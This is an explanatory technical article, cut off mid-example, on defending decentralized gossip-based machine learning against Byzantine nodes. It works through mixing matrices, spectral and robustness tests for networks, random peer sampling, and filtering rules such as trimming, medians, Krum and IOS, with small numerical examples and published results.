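# Filtering versus projection against Byzantine messages in decentralized learning: what each can and cannot guarantee

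## Learning by averaging with neighbours, some of whom may lie

Decentralized learning trains one machine-learning model on many machines without a central server. Each machine, or node, keeps its own data and its own copy of the model, and exchanges copies only with the nodes it is linked to, its neighbours. Hospitals that are not allowed to pool patient records can train a model this way, and so can sensors whose radios reach only a short distance. But a faulty or hostile node can send its neighbours anything, and averaging the copies then spreads the damage through the network. The two main families of defence are filters, which discard messages that look out of place or give them less weight, and projections, which keep every message but limit how far it can move the receiving node's model.

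### The training loop

The usual training method is decentralized stochastic gradient descent (decentralized SGD). In each round, every node goes through four steps:

1. It computes a gradient gᵢ on a small random sample of its own data. The gradient is the direction in which the model's error rises fastest.
2. It moves its model xᵢ a short way in the opposite direction.
3. It sends the result to its neighbours and receives theirs.
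4. It replaces its model by a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' models, xᵢ ← Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ.

Control engineers had studied such schemes for years, mostly for settings where no server was available. Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms?*, argued that the scheme could be better even where one was available. A server must exchange messages with all n nodes in every round, whereas a node in a ring has only two neighbours, however large the ring. In experiments with up to 112 graphics processors, their method ran up to ten times faster than a well-tuned central one when the network was slow. They also noted that the analysis still holds if a node averages before taking its gradient step.

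Versions built to withstand attack usually add momentum, which means the node steps along a running average of its gradients, mᵢ ← βmᵢ + (1 − β)gᵢ, instead of the latest gradient. Averaging reduces sampling noise, which an attacker could otherwise use to hide small, persistent errors.

### Gossip averaging on three nodes

Repeating the fourth step on its own is called gossip averaging. The weights wᵢⱼ form the mixing matrix. Row i lists the weights that node i gives to itself and to the other nodes, with zeros where it has no link. The matrix is row stochastic when no weight is negative and every row sums to one, so each node computes a weighted average. It is doubly stochastic when every column also sums to one. Each node then has the same total influence, and averaging leaves the network-wide mean unchanged.

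A common recipe for doubly stochastic weights is the Metropolis–Hastings rule. Two linked nodes with dᵢ and dⱼ links give each other the weight 1/(1 + max(dᵢ, dⱼ)), and each node keeps the remainder for itself. Take three nodes in a line, A–B–C. B has two links, so both links get the weight 1/3:

| | weight on A | weight on B | weight on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| **B** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
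| **C** | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Suppose each model is a single number, and A holds 0, B holds 3 and C holds 9, with a mean of 4. One round of gossip gives 1, 4 and 7, and a second gives 2, 4 and 6. The mean stays at 4 while A and C move towards it.

The network's Laplacian matrix determines how fast they do so. Each diagonal entry is a node's total link weight, and each off-diagonal entry is minus the weight of the link between two nodes, or zero if they aren't linked. With a weight of one on both links, the rows here are (1, −1, 0), (−1, 2, −1) and (0, −1, 1). Multiplying the matrix by the list of models gives the sum of each node's differences from its neighbours. Gossip subtracts a fraction s of that sum from the node's model, and s = 1/3 reproduces the table above.

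An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a certain pattern of values. This Laplacian multiplies the constant pattern (1, 1, 1) by 0, the pattern (1, 0, −1) by 1 and the pattern (1, −2, 1) by 3. The algebraic connectivity μ2 is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue, so μ2 = 1. Each round of gossip with s = 1/3 therefore multiplies the pattern (1, 0, −1) by 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 and the pattern (1, −2, 1) by 1 − 3/3 = 0. That is why the distances from the mean went from −3, 0 and 3 after the first round to −2, 0 and 2 after the second.

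The spectral gap γ summarizes this in a single number, but the literature defines it in two ways. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2022) uses the contraction rate of the mixing matrix, which is one minus its second-largest eigenvalue modulus. *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2025) uses μ2 divided by the largest Laplacian eigenvalue. Both definitions give 1/3 here because s happens to equal one over that largest eigenvalue. With s = 1/4, the first gives 1/4 and the second still gives 1/3.

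Large sparse networks have small spectral gaps. With Metropolis–Hastings weights, the nodes of a fully connected network reach agreement in one round. On a ring of n nodes, the fraction of the squared disagreement removed in each round scales as 1/n² (Koloskova, Loizou and colleagues, 2020, *A Unified Theory of Decentralized SGD with Changing Topology and Local Updates*). Doubling the size of the ring therefore roughly quadruples the number of rounds needed to reach a given level of agreement.

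A simpler rule, which gives equal weight to oneself and each neighbour, is row stochastic but generally not doubly stochastic. *How Network Topology and Data Heterogeneity Shape Decentralized Learning* (Palmieri, Valerio and colleagues, 2026) shows that a node's long-run influence under this rule is proportional to its number of links plus one. On the line A–B–C the influences are 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7, and the nodes settle at about 3.86 instead of 4. The problem disappears when all nodes have the same number of links. *Decentralized Gossip Learning and Federated Averaging for Histopathology Image Classification* (2026), which applies gossip to microscope images of tissue, includes one such network, a ring where each node gives a third of the weight to itself and a third to each neighbour.

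### What a Byzantine node can do

The term "Byzantine" comes from a 1982 allegory by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease, in which generals must agree on a plan by messenger while traitors among them tell different generals different things. Failing hardware or corrupted data can produce the same behaviour without malice.

Work on decentralized learning generally assumes the worst case. Byzantine nodes know the data, the algorithm and the current model of every honest node. They can collude and can send a different message along each link. They cannot alter an honest node's internal state or tamper with a message between two honest nodes. Honest nodes do not know which of their neighbours are Byzantine. Training aims to minimize the average loss of the honest nodes alone.

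He et al. also require the honest subgraph, the network left after removing Byzantine nodes and their links, to be connected. If it splits in two, honest nodes in one part have no reliable way to learn from the other. They set aside Sybil attacks, in which one attacker floods the network with fake nodes, as a separate problem.

If a Byzantine node Z is linked to B, B has three links, so the Metropolis–Hastings rule gives each link a weight of 1/4 and leaves B with 1/4 for itself. With A, B and C at 0, 3 and 9 again, the honest part of B's average is (0 + 3 + 9)/4 = 3. If Z sends 3,988, B's new model is 3 + 997 = 1,000. Z can move B to any value u by sending 4(u − 3). *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves more generally that if a server combines gradients with any fixed non-zero weights, a single Byzantine worker can make the result equal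 any vector it chooses. The same algebra holds at each node that averages. A and C have no link to Z, but one round later they have moved to about 251 and 256 because they average with B.

Z can also send a value that doesn't look odd, such as 8, which is close to C's honest value of 9. B then moves to 5. If Z sends 8 in every round and the nodes take no gradient steps in between, A, B and C all converge to 8, twice the correct mean.

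### Why links matter more than numbers

In a fully connected network with equal weights, the number of Byzantine nodes is enough to gauge their influence. He and colleagues point out that the number is much less informative in other networks, because a Byzantine node can send a separate message over every link. One attacker with heavy links to all honest nodes can disturb the whole network, while fifty attackers that reach the honest nodes through one light link can do little. He and colleagues therefore use δmax, the largest share of any honest node's mixing weight that Byzantine neighbours hold. In the example, δmax is 1/4, at B. Gaucher and colleagues instead use b, an upper bound on the total Laplacian weight of Byzantine links around any honest node. With unit weights, b bounds the number of Byzantine neighbours of any honest node, and it is 1 in the example.

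Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, measured how much position matters under plain averaging. They trained 50 nodes, five of them Byzantine, to recognize handwritten digits over 30 rounds. In a network with a dense core and a sparse periphery, five attackers placed at random lowered the honest nodes' accuracy by 13.1 percentage points, while five placed by an algorithm lowered it by 20.8. The difference was larger for a backdoor attack, which trains the model to misread any image that carries a small white square. Using the algorithm's placement instead of a random one raised that attack's success rate from 17.0% to 60.6%.

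Their algorithm adds up the weight that flows from Byzantine to honest nodes along paths of every length up to the number of rounds, so it also counts what honest nodes relay. The weight on direct links is therefore an incomplete guide, though a better one than the number of Byzantine nodes. Guarantees for sparse networks usually combine this weight with a measure of how well connected the honest subgraph is, such as μ2 or γ.

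### Why the majority is a poor guide

If all nodes drew their data from the same source, honest messages would tend to cluster, and a node could follow the bulk of them. Usually the data differ from node to node. The standard measure of this heterogeneity, ζ², is an upper bound on the average squared distance between an honest node's gradient and the mean honest gradient.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, give a minimal example in which an odd number of workers alternately hold −1 and +1. The true mean is close to 0, but the median is −1 or +1, whichever has one more holder. They then trained 20 workers on handwritten digits through a central server, with some digits much rarer than others and no attackers. When the data differed between workers, plain averaging reached 98.75% accuracy and a median taken separately for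 each parameter reached 80.36%. The model trained with the median had in effect learned only the two or three most common digits.

An attacker can exploit this without sending messages that look false. In a second test, five Byzantine workers out of 25 copied one honest worker. The median's accuracy fell to 64.27%, while plain averaging stayed at 92.73%.

Sparse networks make this problem worse, because a node may receive only one message from a whole region. In an experiment by He and colleagues, a single link joined two tightly connected groups, one with the digits 0 to 4 and the other with 5 to 9. Three existing robust rules stuck at 50% accuracy even with no attacker, because they treated the one message from the other group as an outlier.

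*Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Robust Aggregation Rules* (Wu, Chen and Ling, 2022) shows that such a deadlock can be permanent. In its example, six honest nodes form two groups of three, and each group starts at the value that suits its own data. Each node takes the median of five values, three from its own group (including the node itself) and two from the other group. The median is always the value the node already holds, so no node ever moves.

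### Filtering and projection

Filtering compares the messages that arrive from different neighbours in one round, and discards or down-weights the outliers. Suppose B drops the message farthest from the average of all four values, then averages the rest equally. If Z sends 3,988, B drops it and moves to 4, the honest mean. But if Z sends 8, the average is 5 and the farthest message is A's honest 0. B drops that instead and ends at 6.67, which is worse than the 5 that plain averaging gives. Practical filters choose what to drop more carefully, but they all have to judge which messages are outliers.

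Projection, or clipping, applies the same rule to every neighbour. B measures how far each received model is from its own and shortens any difference longer than a set radius τ to length τ, keeping its direction. With τ = 2, B counts Z's message as 5 whether Z sends 3,988 or 8, so Z can shift B by at most 2 × 1/4 = 0.5 in a round. The same limit changes the honest neighbours' values, so C's 9 counts as 5 and A's 0 counts as 1. B ends at 3.5 under either attack. It would have reached 3.75 if Z had sent B's own value back and B had clipped nothing. The method becomes plain averaging if the radius is very large, and B ignores all its neighbours if the radius is zero.

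### Bias, disagreement and preserved weights

Bias is how far the honest nodes' average drifts from its correct value. Disagreement is the spread of their models around their average, (1/|H|) Σ‖xᵢ − x̄‖², where H is the set of honest nodes and x̄ is their average. In the round where Z sends 8 and B averages plainly, the honest models go from 0, 3 and 9 to 0.75, 5 and 7.5. Disagreement falls from 14 to about 7.8, but the average rises from 4 to about 4.4, which gives a squared bias of 0.17.

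Gaucher and colleagues describe this as the basic trade-off of robust communication: exchanging models reduces the variance between nodes but also lets attackers inject bias. The exchange can be worthwhile for a single round but harmful over many. If Z repeats its 8 indefinitely, the honest nodes' disagreement goes to zero, but their mean ends up 4 away from where it should be. Close agreement among honest nodes is therefore weak evidence that a defence has worked.

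The third criterion is whether a defence preserves the mixing weights. A rule that drops or shrinks messages changes who influences whom. Wu and colleagues compare each rule with the weighted average of honest models that it approximates. If those weights are not doubly stochastic, training favours some honest nodes' data over others'. Their bound on the long-run error has separate contributions from Byzantine bias, disagreement and this imbalance. They measure the imbalance by how far the column sums of the honest weights differ from one. It can remain even without Byzantine nodes.

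## Checking whether the network can be defended

In some networks, no filter or projection can protect the honest nodes, because the messages they receive are consistent with two situations that require different answers. The only remedy is to change which nodes communicate with each other.

### A connected honest subgraph

Since nobody knows in advance which nodes are Byzantine, the honest subgraph must be connected for every possible choice of Byzantine nodes. A network's connectivity is the smallest number of nodes whose removal splits it. A ring has connectivity 2, so two attackers can split it if they are not next to each other.

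*Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) cites a stricter result from distributed computing. If the connectivity is 2F or less, F attackers can disrupt agreement whatever algorithm the honest nodes use. One attacker is therefore enough on a ring. If the connectivity is at least 2F + 1, some algorithms can reach agreement, provided each attacker must send the same message to all its neighbours. But these algorithms tend to require a lot of computation, and they need information that gossiping nodes don't have, such as which independent paths connect distant nodes.

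### Two worlds that look the same

A connected honest subgraph is not sufficient, as He and colleagues prove with a small construction. Take two cliques, A and B, each made of n nodes that are all linked to one another. One link joins A to B, and a single Byzantine node Z has one link to each clique. All nodes in A hold the value 0. A has two links to the outside, and its nodes have no information about which one leads to an honest node.

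- **World 1.** All nodes in B also hold 0, so the true average is 0. Z pretends to belong to another clique of n nodes that all hold 1.
- **World 2.** All nodes in B hold 1, so the true average is 0.5. Z pretends to belong to a clique of n nodes that all hold 0.

In both worlds, A sees one outside clique with zeros and another with ones, so any algorithm produces the same answer v in A in both. The error is |v| in World 1 and |v − 0.5| in World 2, so at least one error is 0.25 or more. Extra communication rounds and larger cliques don't lower this bound. With n = 100, Z is one of 201 nodes and holds 2 of the 9,903 links.

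Z can imitate a whole clique because A learns about nodes it isn't linked to only through the messages it receives over its own links. Digital signatures would make this harder, but He and colleagues reject them for general networks because every node would need an identifier known to all the others, and the number of messages would grow with the square of the number of nodes.

### Counting links between groups

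The older test for a defensible network comes from research on trimming, a filter for single numbers. Each node discards the highest received values above its own and the lowest below it, up to F on each side, where F is the largest number of Byzantine neighbours that any honest node may have. It then averages the remaining values with its own. F equals b when every weight is 1.

High connectivity doesn't guarantee that trimming works, as *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) points out. Suppose a network consists of two cliques of 10 nodes, and each node has one link to a counterpart in the other clique. Disconnecting this network requires removing 10 nodes. But if all nodes in one clique hold 0, all nodes in the other hold 1, and F = 1, every node receives exactly one value that differs from its own and discards it, so the values never change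 even though no attacker is present.

LeBlanc and colleagues therefore introduced a different measure, network robustness. A group of nodes is r-reachable if at least one member has r or more neighbours outside the group. A network is r-robust if, for any two non-empty groups that don't overlap, at least one is r-reachable. The two facing cliques are only 1-robust, since no node has more than one neighbour on the other side.

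If a network is (2F + 1)-robust, trimming succeeds against any set of Byzantine nodes that puts at most F of them beside each honest node. Sundaram and Gharesifard (2016), in *Distributed Optimization Under Adversarial Nodes*, prove this in three steps:

1. A Byzantine value that survives trimming lies between two honest values, so a mixture of those two can replace it. Each trimmed average is thus equivalent to a weighted average of honest values alone.
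2. In this equivalent average, a node gives substantial weight to all but at most 2F of its neighbours.
3. A (2F + 1)-robust network can lose 2F incoming links at every node and still have a node from which information can reach all the others. The honest values therefore keep mixing.

Success here means that the honest nodes agree on a value within the range of their starting values, though not necessarily on the average. If they start at 0, 3 and 9, any common value from 0 to 9 qualifies. For models with a single parameter, Sundaram and Gharesifard show that if the nodes also take gradient steps of suitably shrinking size, the honest nodes end up in the range spanned by their individual optima.

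Sundaram and Gharesifard show that if an algorithm always finds the exact optimum when all nodes are honest, an attacker can make the other nodes converge to a target value it chooses. The attacker invents a loss function that would put the network's optimum at that target, then follows the algorithm faithfully with the invented function. The other nodes cannot detect the attack, because the function could have come from real data. The attack works even in a fully connected network, but it requires that honest loss functions can differ almost arbitrarily. Analyses of Byzantine-robust learning usually exclude that case by assuming a finite ζ², the bound on how much honest gradients differ.

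The threshold of 2F + 1 cannot be lowered in general. According to *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022), for every F there is a 2F-robust network in which trimming fails to reach agreement. Trimming does reach agreement in some 2F-robust networks. Sundaram and Gharesifard give a 2-robust example in which trimming with F = 1 tolerates any single attacker that sends all its neighbours the same value.

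The test applies to the whole network, so it doesn't require guessing which nodes are Byzantine. Its main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. A network of 50 nodes has more than 10²³ pairs of groups to compare, and *Competition-Based Resilience in Distributed Quadratic Optimization* (2022) describes the check as computationally prohibitive for large networks. The paper also notes that networks with three links per node never reach a useful level of robustness. He and colleagues add that such combinatorial measures cannot easily account for unequal mixing weights or show how fast the nodes converge.

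### The spectral limit

The newer test uses b and μ2, the algebraic connectivity of the honest subgraph. Gaucher and colleagues call an algorithm r-robust on a network if it always brings the honest models closer, on average, to their original mean:

(1/|H|) Σ‖xᵢ⁺ − x̄‖² ≤ r · (1/|H|) Σ‖xᵢ − x̄‖², with r < 1.

Here xᵢ⁺ is node i's model after the algorithm runs, and x̄ is the mean of the honest nodes' models before it runs. The inequality must hold for every set of starting models. Gaucher and colleagues prove that no algorithm can meet this standard on all networks with a given μ2 and b unless 2b < μ2.

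Their proof extends the two-worlds argument to networks with many links. It uses three cliques of m nodes, where each node also has k neighbours in each of the other two. One clique is Byzantine, and the honest nodes don't know which.

Suppose first that the nodes in clique 1 hold x, clique 2 reports x and clique 3 reports y. If clique 3 is Byzantine, the honest nodes all hold x already, so an r-robust algorithm must leave their values unchanged. But clique 1 would receive the same messages if clique 2 were Byzantine instead, so its nodes must stay at x in that case too.

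Let clique 1 hold x and clique 2 hold y, both honest. Clique 3 reports x to clique 1 and y to clique 2. Each honest clique receives its own value from one neighbouring clique, so neither moves. The error stays the same, which contradicts r < 1.

Every honest node here has k Byzantine neighbours, so b = k with unit weights, and the honest subgraph has μ2 = 2k. Neither value depends on the size of the cliques. With m = 100 and k = 1, each honest node has 100 honest neighbours and one Byzantine neighbour, yet no algorithm is r-robust.

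Suppose the honest nodes are split into two equal halves. With unit weights, μ2 is at most twice the average number of links each honest node has to the other half. So 2b < μ2 can hold only if, for every such split, this average is more than b. Links within a half don't count toward the average, however many there are.

In a complete graph, where every node has a link to every other, μ2 equals the number of honest nodes. With 10 honest nodes the condition is 2b < 10, which allows at most 4 attackers. Five attackers would make up exactly one third of the 15 nodes, so the condition matches the classical limit that fewer than a third may be Byzantine. In a ring of 10 honest nodes, μ2 is 2 − 2cos(36°), or about 0.38. A single attacker beside any node gives 2b = 2, which is more than five times μ2, so the condition fails. The table also includes networks made of two cliques, one of which Gaucher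 and colleagues used in their experiments.

| Honest subgraph, unit weights | μ2 | Largest b with 2b < μ2 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete graph of 10 nodes | 10 | 4 |
| Ring of 10 nodes | 0.38 | 0 |
| Two cliques of 10, joined by one link | below 0.2 | 0 |
| Two cliques of 10, one link across per node | 2 | 0 |
| Two cliques of 13, eight links across per node | 16 | 7 |

Multiplying all weights by the same factor doesn't change the result of the check, because b and μ2 change by that same factor. With Metropolis–Hastings weights, an attacker cannot gain influence by lying about its number of links. The attacker's weight at an honest node with dᵢ links is never more than 1/(dᵢ + 1).

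Passing the test doesn't mean that a particular rule will work, because practical rules need a wider margin. For example, the clipping rule that Gaucher and colleagues propose needs 4b < μ2.

### What a failed test does not prove

If 2b is at least μ2, no guarantee that relies only on these two numbers can apply. The theorem shows that any given algorithm fails on at least one network with those values. Gaucher and colleagues stress that this does not prove failure on every such network. A guarantee based on other properties of a specific network could still hold.

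For example, in a ring of 1,000 nodes, each linked to the ten nearest nodes on either side, μ2 is about 0.015, so the network fails the spectral test with a single attacker. But it is at least 3-robust, because a group whose members each have at most two neighbours outside it must fill about four fifths of the ring, and two disjoint groups cannot both do that. Trimming with F = 1 therefore still brings the honest nodes to agreement within the range of their starting values, though not necessarily near the mean of those values.

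A graph can also pass the spectral test and fail the older one. A complete graph of 14 nodes with 4 attackers passes the spectral test because 8 < 10, but it is only 7-robust, and the older test requires it to be 9-robust. Gaucher and colleagues leave the exact relation between the two measures open. An ordinary ring is so weakly connected that one attacker in it can disrupt agreement under any algorithm.

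### Where the attackers sit

Both b and μ2 depend on which nodes are Byzantine, so the same network can pass or fail with the same number of attackers. For example, suppose a network has two teams of four nodes and three connectors. Every node links to the rest of its team but not to the other team, and the connectors link to everyone. μ2 then equals the number of honest connectors. If one team member is Byzantine, μ2 is 3 and b is 1, so the network passes. If one connector is Byzantine instead, b is still 1 but μ2 falls to 2, so the network fails.

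A defender should therefore test the worst plausible placement. Five attackers among 50 nodes can occupy about 2.1 million sets of positions, which a computer can check one by one, but this soon becomes impractical in larger networks. Limiting the number of attackers beside each node doesn't solve the problem, because many attackers can still fit within that limit across the whole network. Sundaram and Gharesifard prove that finding the size of the largest set of attackers such a limit allows is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known.

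The placement search by Gabrielli and Tolomei finds dangerous positions with less computation. It starts with no attackers and repeatedly adds the node that most increases the total weight flowing from Byzantine to honest nodes during training. It then tries replacing one chosen node at a time and stops when no replacement raises the total. The first stage takes roughly a million elementary operations for 50 nodes, 5 attackers and 30 rounds, and requires no training.

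Simpler ways of finding the most damaging positions for attackers are unreliable. In networks that link nodes close together on a map, placing attackers at the nodes with the most links lowered accuracy by 15.3 percentage points, about the same as random placement (15.2). The first stage of the search found positions that lowered it by 20.8 points. In a network of similar, evenly linked cliques, however, random placement already lowered accuracy by 19.8 points, and the search added only about one more.

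Robust rules don't remove the effect of attacker placement. Gabrielli and Tolomei also tested BALANCE, a filter that accepts a neighbour's model only if it is close enough to the node's own. They used two networks from BALANCE's original evaluation, each with 4 attackers among 20 nodes. With the attackers in their original positions, a backdoor succeeded on 39.2% of marked images in a random network and 16.0% in a ring. Moving the attackers to the positions found by the search raised these rates to 99.8% and 82.4%.

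Earlier evaluations mostly placed attackers at random or by hand, so their results may be too favourable. The search maximizes influence under plain averaging rather than minimizing μ2 or maximizing b, so a network that passes the spectral test at the positions the search finds could still fail at others.

### Adding links

If the network fails the check, the most direct remedy is to add links between its weakly connected parts. In the 11-node example, linking each member of one team to a counterpart in the other adds four links. When the connector is Byzantine, these raise μ2 from 2 to 4. With them, the network passes wherever a single attacker is placed.

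He et al. recommend adding links at random. In their attack-free experiment with two groups that hold different digits, one extra random link between the groups raised the spectral gap of the mixing matrix from 0.0154 to 0.0286. The extra link made plain averaging and their clipping method converge faster, but it did not help the three existing robust rules.

However, faster mixing does not necessarily make a network secure. If some honest node has one attacker as a neighbor, two equal cliques can pass the spectral test only if they have more than one link between them per node on average, so adding one or two links between large cliques is far too few. New links can also increase b by connecting honest nodes to attackers. Sensors with short-range radios may be unable to add long links.

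### Drawing new peers every round

*Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui, 2025) replaces the fixed network with random sampling. In each round, every honest node takes a gradient step with momentum, requests the models of s other nodes picked at random, and combines them with its own using a robust rule. Attackers cannot keep a favourable position because the neighbours change every round.

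Nodes request models instead of accepting whatever others send. This matters because if senders chose the recipients, an attacker could contact every honest node in every round.

Any single draw may still contain many attackers. El Mrini and colleagues therefore estimate the largest number of attackers that any honest node is likely to draw in any round of training. They divide this number by s + 1, the number of models a node combines when it draws s peers and includes its own model. The result, which they call the effective adversarial fraction, has to stay below one half. In one experiment, 10 of 100 nodes were Byzantine and each node drew 15 peers. A draw contained about 1.5 attackers on average, but the estimated worst case over 200 rounds was 7. The effective adversarial fraction was therefore 7/16, or 0.44. With more than 10 attackers, it would have passed one half.

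The number of peers needed grows only with the logarithm of the network's size, so the total number of messages per round grows as n log n instead of n². El Mrini and colleagues prove that a suitable worst-case bound holds with probability p if

s ≥ max{1/(1/2 − φ)², 3/φ} · ln(4T|H|/(1 − p)) + 2,

where φ is the share of Byzantine nodes and T the number of rounds. This formula is very cautious for small networks. In the experiment with 100 nodes, a probability of 99% would require 476 peers, more than the network contains. El Mrini and colleagues choose s from the probability distribution of the draws instead.

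The largest simulation had 100,000 nodes, 10% of them Byzantine. With 30 peers per draw, honest models remained in the majority at every honest node for all 200 rounds. A binomial estimate puts the chance that at least one honest node would draw a Byzantine majority during those rounds at about 6%. The simulation only counted attackers and did not train any models.

The training experiments were much smaller. The method reached high accuracy on handwritten digits against three known attacks, both in the 100-node setting and with 6 attackers among 30 nodes. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, 20 nodes with 3 attackers reached close to 75% accuracy when each drew 6 peers. Contacting all 19 others gave about the same accuracy but took roughly three times as much communication. The method also did better than robust rules on fixed random networks with the same number of links, especially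 when links were few.

The convergence proof does not cover the CIFAR-10 result, because it requires at least seven honest models in every draw, counting the node's own, and a worst-case draw in that experiment contained only four.

Nodes can use random peers only if each node can reach all the others about equally easily, as El Mrini and colleagues assume. Hospitals connected over the internet may meet that condition, but short-range sensors don't. The nodes also need a shared clock and a trustworthy list of participants to draw from. An attacker who can add fake nodes to the list raises the expected share of Byzantine nodes in every draw.

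## Filtering out suspicious messages

In a network that passes these checks, an honest node still has to decide which messages look suspicious. Some filters compare the messages with one another, and others compare them with the node's own model. Most filters need an upper bound q on the number of Byzantine neighbours. With unit weights, q plays the same role as b and F.

*Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025) sorts filters into two groups. Dimension-wise filters treat each parameter of the model as a separate list of numbers, while vector-wise filters accept or reject whole models. Vector-wise filters mainly use additions and multiplications. When nodes encrypt their messages, these operations take less computation than the comparisons needed to sort every parameter.

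### Trimming each parameter

The trimming rule behind the older network test is the Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced algorithm, or W-MSR. A node using it discards up to F values above its own and up to F below. *Robustness of Information Diffusion Algorithms to Locally Bounded Adversaries* (2011) gives an early statement of the rule. The node has to know F, but not the shape of the network or which neighbours are Byzantine.

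Byzantine values that survive the filter cannot pull an honest node outside the range of the honest starting values. Suppose a Byzantine value above the node's own survives. The node must then have removed F values at least as large. At most F neighbours are Byzantine and one of them sent the survivor, so at least one removed value was honest. The survivor therefore lies between the node's own value and another honest value. The same argument applies to values below the node's own. *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks* (2022) formalizes the algorithm in Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

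The coordinate-wise trimmed mean extends this to models with many parameters. Wu and colleagues describe a version in which a node discards the q largest and q smallest of its neighbours' values for each parameter, then averages the rest with its own value. Unlike W-MSR, this rule always discards 2q values, even if they all lie on the same side of the node's own value. It may discard different neighbours' values for different parameters, so the result is generally not an average of complete models.

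The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter across the models, including the node's own. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the models. The two are the same for single numbers, but in higher dimensions nodes have to approximate the geometric median iteratively, which He et al. did in eight steps. Neither median requires q, but both require a majority of the models to be honest.

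### Selecting whole models

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced for training with a central server, selects one of the models it receives. For each of the S models a node has, including its own, the node adds up the squared distances to the S − q − 2 nearest others. It then adopts the model with the smallest total. A Byzantine model can be chosen only if it lies close to several others. But because Krum adopts a single model, it loses the benefit of averaging.

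In nearest-neighbour averaging, a node compares the models it receives only with its own. It drops the q farthest and averages the rest with its own model. Gaucher and colleagues generalize this to networks with unequal weights. Their version removes a total weight of exactly b, starting with the neighbours whose models are farthest from the node's own, so the last neighbour affected may lose only part of its weight.

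Wu and colleagues' own filter, iterative outlier scissor (IOS), measures distances from an average that it recalculates after each removal:

1. The node starts with all the received models and its own, using doubly stochastic mixing weights.
2. It computes their weighted average.
3. It removes the neighbour's model farthest from that average. It never removes its own.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has removed q models, then adopts the weighted average of the rest.

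Recalculating the average matters when there are several attackers, because one extreme message can pull the first average so far that another Byzantine message looks ordinary. Once the extreme message is removed, the other may stand out from the new average.

In the running example, B holds 3, A holds 0, C holds 9 and Z is Byzantine. Suppose B gains another honest neighbour, D, which holds 4. The honest values that B sees, including its own, still average 4. The table gives B's new value under each rule, with equal weights and q = 1. The last column gives the lowest and highest values that Z can cause through its choice of message.

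| Rule | Z sends 3,988 | Z sends 8 | Lowest and highest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 800.8 | 4.8 | no limit |
| Trimmed mean | 5.33 | 5 | 2.33 and 5.33 |
| Median | 4 | 4 | 3 and 4 |
| Krum | 3 | 3 | 0 and 4 |
| Nearest-neighbour averaging | 4 | 3.75 | 1 and 4 |
| IOS | 4 | 6 | 0.67 and 6.67 |

Every filter removes the advantage of sending an enormous number. Nearest-neighbour averaging and IOS discard 3,988 and recover the honest mean exactly. The trimmed mean discards both 3,988 and, from the other end, A's honest 0, so B ends up too high. If Z sends 8, IOS keeps it and discards A's 0, which leaves B with a larger error than plain averaging would.

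The median looks best here only because the middle value happens to equal the honest mean. When honest nodes hold different data, the median can be one of the worst choices.

### Testing models by similarity or loss

Some filters use a threshold instead of removing a fixed number of messages. *Screen Before You Fetch* (2025) describes the basic similarity test, in which a node keeps the neighbours whose models lie within a certain radius of its own. It assumes that fewer than half of any node's neighbours are Byzantine.

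BALANCE is a filter of this kind. Its radius is proportional to the length of the node's own model vector and shrinks during training, because honest models are expected to grow closer. The user sets the initial radius and how fast it shrinks, rather than q. If all the models are close together, the node keeps them all. But the filter can accept a dishonest model and reject an honest one. With a radius of 5.5, B would accept Z's 8, which is 5 away, and reject C's honest 9, which is 6 away.

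UBAR, which its developers first called MOZI, adds a test on the node's own data. As He and colleagues describe it, a node does the following:

1. It keeps a set share of its neighbours, choosing those whose models are closest to its own.
2. It computes the loss of each remaining model on a random sample of its own data, and keeps those that do at least as well as its own model.
3. If none passes, it uses the neighbour's model with the lowest loss.
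4. It averages the models it has kept, mixes the result with its own model in a set proportion, and takes a gradient step.

The node needs an estimate of the share of its neighbours that are honest, and it has to run every remaining model on a sample of data. A harmful model has to perform well on that sample to pass, so being close to the node's own model is not enough.

He et al. object that the loss test works only if all nodes draw their data from the same source. A node that has seen only the digits 0 to 4 will measure a high loss for a good model trained on 5 to 9, and so reject the neighbour it could learn most from.

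Loss tests are still used, as in *FedSharp* (2026). A node can first screen out models whose score exceeds a threshold. It then averages a limited number of the remaining models, choosing those with the lowest loss on a sample of its own data. A model doesn't have to have a lower loss than the node's own to be chosen, but the ranking favours neighbours with similar data.

### Why the range guarantee fails for large models

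W-MSR guarantees that a single number stays within the range of honest values. The natural equivalent for whole models is the convex hull of the honest models, which is the set of all their weighted averages. For three models with two parameters each, the hull is a triangle.

Trimming each parameter separately does not guarantee that a model stays inside the hull. Suppose there are no Byzantine nodes and three honest nodes hold (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Their coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0). Each of its parameters lies within the honest range, but the parameters of every honest model add up to 1, and so do those of any weighted average of them. The median's parameters add up to 0, so it is outside the hull.

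A better filter cannot solve this problem unless the network has very many nodes. Gaucher and colleagues cite a 2014 result by Nitin Vaidya that a system with f Byzantine nodes and d parameters needs at least (d + 2)f + 1 nodes if the honest nodes must agree on a point in the hull by repeatedly updating their models.

An example with two parameters and one attacker shows why. Three honest nodes hold models at the corners P, Q and R of a triangle, and all four nodes are linked to one another. The attacker sends each honest node a copy of that node's own model.

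- The node at P sees P, P, Q and R. It knows that its own model is honest, but any one of the other three could be Byzantine.
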